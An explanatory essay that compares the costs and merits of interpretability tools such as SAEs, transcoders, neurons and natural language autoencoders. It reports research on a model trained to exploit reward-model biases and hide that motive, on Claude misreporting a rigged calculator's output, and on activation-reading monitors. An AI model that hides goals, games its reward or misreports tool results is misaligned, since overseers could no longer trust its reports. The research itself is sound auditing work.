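In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. After the probe tests, the team gave basic SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the tests alone would not have been enough to justify that decision. Other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget information, and most of the successes came from rather contrived tasks. The team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they beat the alternatives.

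In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a wider move from reverse-engineering models to "pragmatic interpretability", which means starting from a safety problem and measuring whether a method helps solve it. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, so it still considered dictionaries worth training for others to use.

### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe can only detect a concept its user has already thought of. An SAE is trained without labels, so a person can browse its latents and find concepts they weren't expecting. This is the main reply to the probe results, and several people made versions of it in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post.

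Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the tests didn't show much about SAEs in particular. In his view, they tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, and the answer might be no even with a perfect SAE. Another commenter pointed out that a probe learns the dataset's definition of "harmful", while an SAE may have learned the model's own, slightly different idea. Someone studying the model would want to know about that difference, even though it would be a problem for someone building a filter.

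The Google DeepMind researchers agreed that SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses, but thought a gap as large as the one they found still counted against SAEs. One of them also doubted that SAEs suggest hypotheses any better than methods that don't require a lot of work up front.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unforeseen problems. He puts more weight on cases where someone knows what the problem is but has no data that isolates it. If every doctor in the training data is male, as in the SCR benchmark, a classifier for profession may rely on gender, and no probe trained on the same data can separate the two. With an SAE, a person can read the labels of the latents the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender. This worked in a test that Marks helped run, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier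 than it had seemed.

The larger the dictionary, the more these hypotheses have to be worth to justify its cost. At $60 an hour for staff, a $180 SAE pays for itself if it saves three hours of thinking about what to look for. A CLT for DeepSeek-V3 would have to save more than 18,000 hours, even at the optimistic estimate of $1.1 million.

### Neurons are already there

Analyzing a model's existing neurons requires no additional training. The original objection to using them was that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, but recent work suggests this is mostly true of its weaker activations.

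In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what transcoders add beyond a model's own neurons. A neuron's activity in current models can be positive or negative, and they treated each sign as a separate unit. They then kept only the 50 or so strongest units on each token, which turns an MLP block into a sparse dictionary.

A transcoder latent counted as a match for a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's. The comparison covered 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Matching latents were usually a small part of the dictionary but accounted for around half of the activations in late layers. For Gemma 3, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

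The matching latents also seem to be the most reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million latents twice, using different random seeds, and about 91% of the matching latents reappeared, compared with about 1% of the others. They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian (its response to small changes in the input) with the MLP block's. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the matching latents alone, but about 0.05 for the remaining latents.

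The same study also examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoder latents that mattered for addition mostly matched these neurons, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

With one extra matrix trained to correct the output, neurons preserved the predictions of Gemma 3 4B better than transcoders did. The matrix has 6.6 million entries, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents has 1.3 billion parameters. But the neurons reconstructed the MLP output much less accurately than the transcoders. Their attribution graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than graphs from TopK transcoders.

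Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. In the chosen unit's strongest example, the phrase triggered the activation 75.6% of the time for transcoder latents and almost never for neurons. The figure was far lower for the Qwen3 transcoders in their Matryoshka comparison, so the result depends heavily on the dictionary. Transcoders can also separate mixed meanings. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings, while some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into the single meaning "red".

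#### What this means for training transcoders

For late layers, it makes sense to look at the neurons first and train a transcoder only if the neurons are too coarse. This approach is less useful in early layers, where few latents match neurons.

A team training a sparse dictionary can start each encoder vector from a neuron instead of a random direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this made training converge faster and left fewer dead latents. The share of latents resembling a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, partly because many latents in their TopK transcoders hardly moved from their starting values.

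The study gives less support to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In two open CLTs, the more a latent relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This result is preliminary, but it fits the evidence that CLTs can skip steps. However, a latent that doesn't match a neuron isn't necessarily wrong.

Researchers at Goodfire go further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper from November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports that neurons are sparse, have short descriptions and behave predictably. One neuron responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, which may explain how a mostly clear neuron can seem to mix unrelated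 concepts.

Using neurons avoids the cost of training a dictionary, but the neurons still have to be labelled. DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 30 million neurons, or 60 million units if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Describing and scoring all 60 million with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $140,000, twice as much as for a dictionary with 30 million latents.

#### Models that are sparse from the start

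A developer could also train a language model with sparse connections or activity, so that nobody has to decompose it afterwards, but would then have to pay for pretraining. Repeating the pretraining of Gemma 2 2B would take about 17,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or $50,000, even if sparsity added nothing to the cost. A CLT with 2 million latents for the existing Gemma would take 220 H100-hours, or $650. The real difference would probably be larger, because chips gain little speed from scattered zeros. Studying a sparse model also wouldn't explain the models people already use, unless both turn out to work in the same way.

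### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of listing latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the verbaliser to increase the reward

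$$r = -\|x - \hat{x}(z)\|^2$$

so that it learns to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation $x$.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

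#### Training and running costs

Reinforcement learning for an NLA on one layer of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. This costs about $1,700, excluding the summaries and the initial training. The NLA then explained 71% of the variance, similar to many SAEs.

The next table compares this with the other tools for one layer of the same model. All chip times except the NLA's are calculated at 50% utilisation, and the labelling costs use Luna's prices.

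| Tool | Chip time | Chip cost | Labelling | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, 200 prompts | 5 seconds | Under 1 cent | None | Two contrasting sets of prompts |
| Linear probe, 4,046 prompts | 2 minutes | 9 cents | None | Labelled examples |
| Neurons, both signs | None | None | $100 | Nothing |
| SAE, 262,144 latents, 8 billion tokens | 190 H100-hours | $560 | $600 | Nothing |
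| NLA | 576 H100-hours | $1,700 | None | Nothing |

An NLA costs about three times as much to train as the SAE, but only about one and a half times as much when the cost of labeling the SAE is included.

Using the NLA takes nearly 10,000 times as much compute as using the SAE. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which takes about 27 trillion FLOPs with Gemma 3 27B. Encoding the same activation with the SAE takes about 3 billion. If the NLA's output cost $10 per million tokens, the price of GPT-6.2 Sol's output, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost $50. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

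The Jacobian lens is a less compute-intensive way to read activations. It uses one matrix per layer, computed by averaging Jacobians over many token positions, to show the concepts that the model represents there. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that leaves out groups of activations with poor readings. This version was better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. For Gemma 3 27B, each layer's matrix would have about 29 million entries, a hundredth of the SAE's parameters.

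#### How far to trust the text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the prompt, and more training didn't make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on neighbouring tokens.

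People can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but a claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to check. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE applies a fixed, simple calculation, so it is less able to add information that isn't there.

The descriptions have some connection to behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits before the model had started the line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

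The best direct comparison with SAEs is an auditing test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

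The SAE had latents for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them. It had been trained only on general text, and earlier work found that an SAE could help when its training data included the documents that taught the model about these biases. The NLA's training text didn't include those documents either, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the biases. This is an advantage when the important concept is rare. Still, the NLA failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the output of an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned the motive.

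### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact, the approach behind SAEs and attribution graphs. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

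Some of the reasons have little to do with dictionary quality. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking during the attacks.

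But the team also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while turning activations into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Given how much compute an NLA required in May, these monitors presumably read only a small share of tokens or use a method that needs less compute.

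### The case for still paying for dictionaries

The best argument for dictionaries is that they can show how a model reached its answer. In a November 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that "harm" and "refusal" latents in the dictionary together made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%. A steering vector made from harmful and harmless prompts might have restored accuracy too, but it wouldn't have shown that reduced attention to the correct option caused the errors.

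Researchers can also use dictionaries to check findings from other tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 as though the calculator had returned it. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph then showed latents for "ends with 91" on the original question, which outweighed the calculator's result. The NLA was quicker to use, but it could not trace this influence as the graph did.

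Researchers made some discoveries with dictionaries first. For example, they used dictionaries to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, and a year later they used the NLA to find the same thing in Opus 4.6.

These examples support having a dictionary more than having a huge one. The extra width mainly adds rare concepts, and in the auditing test the NLA did better with such a concept. Latents also may not be the model's real units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well while missing most of its features.

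Dictionaries have a much clearer advantage for searching a lot of text. Once Gemma 3 27B has processed a billion tokens, encoding one layer's activations with the SAE takes less than two H100-hours, or about $5. At $10 per million tokens, describing the same activations with an NLA would cost $5 million.
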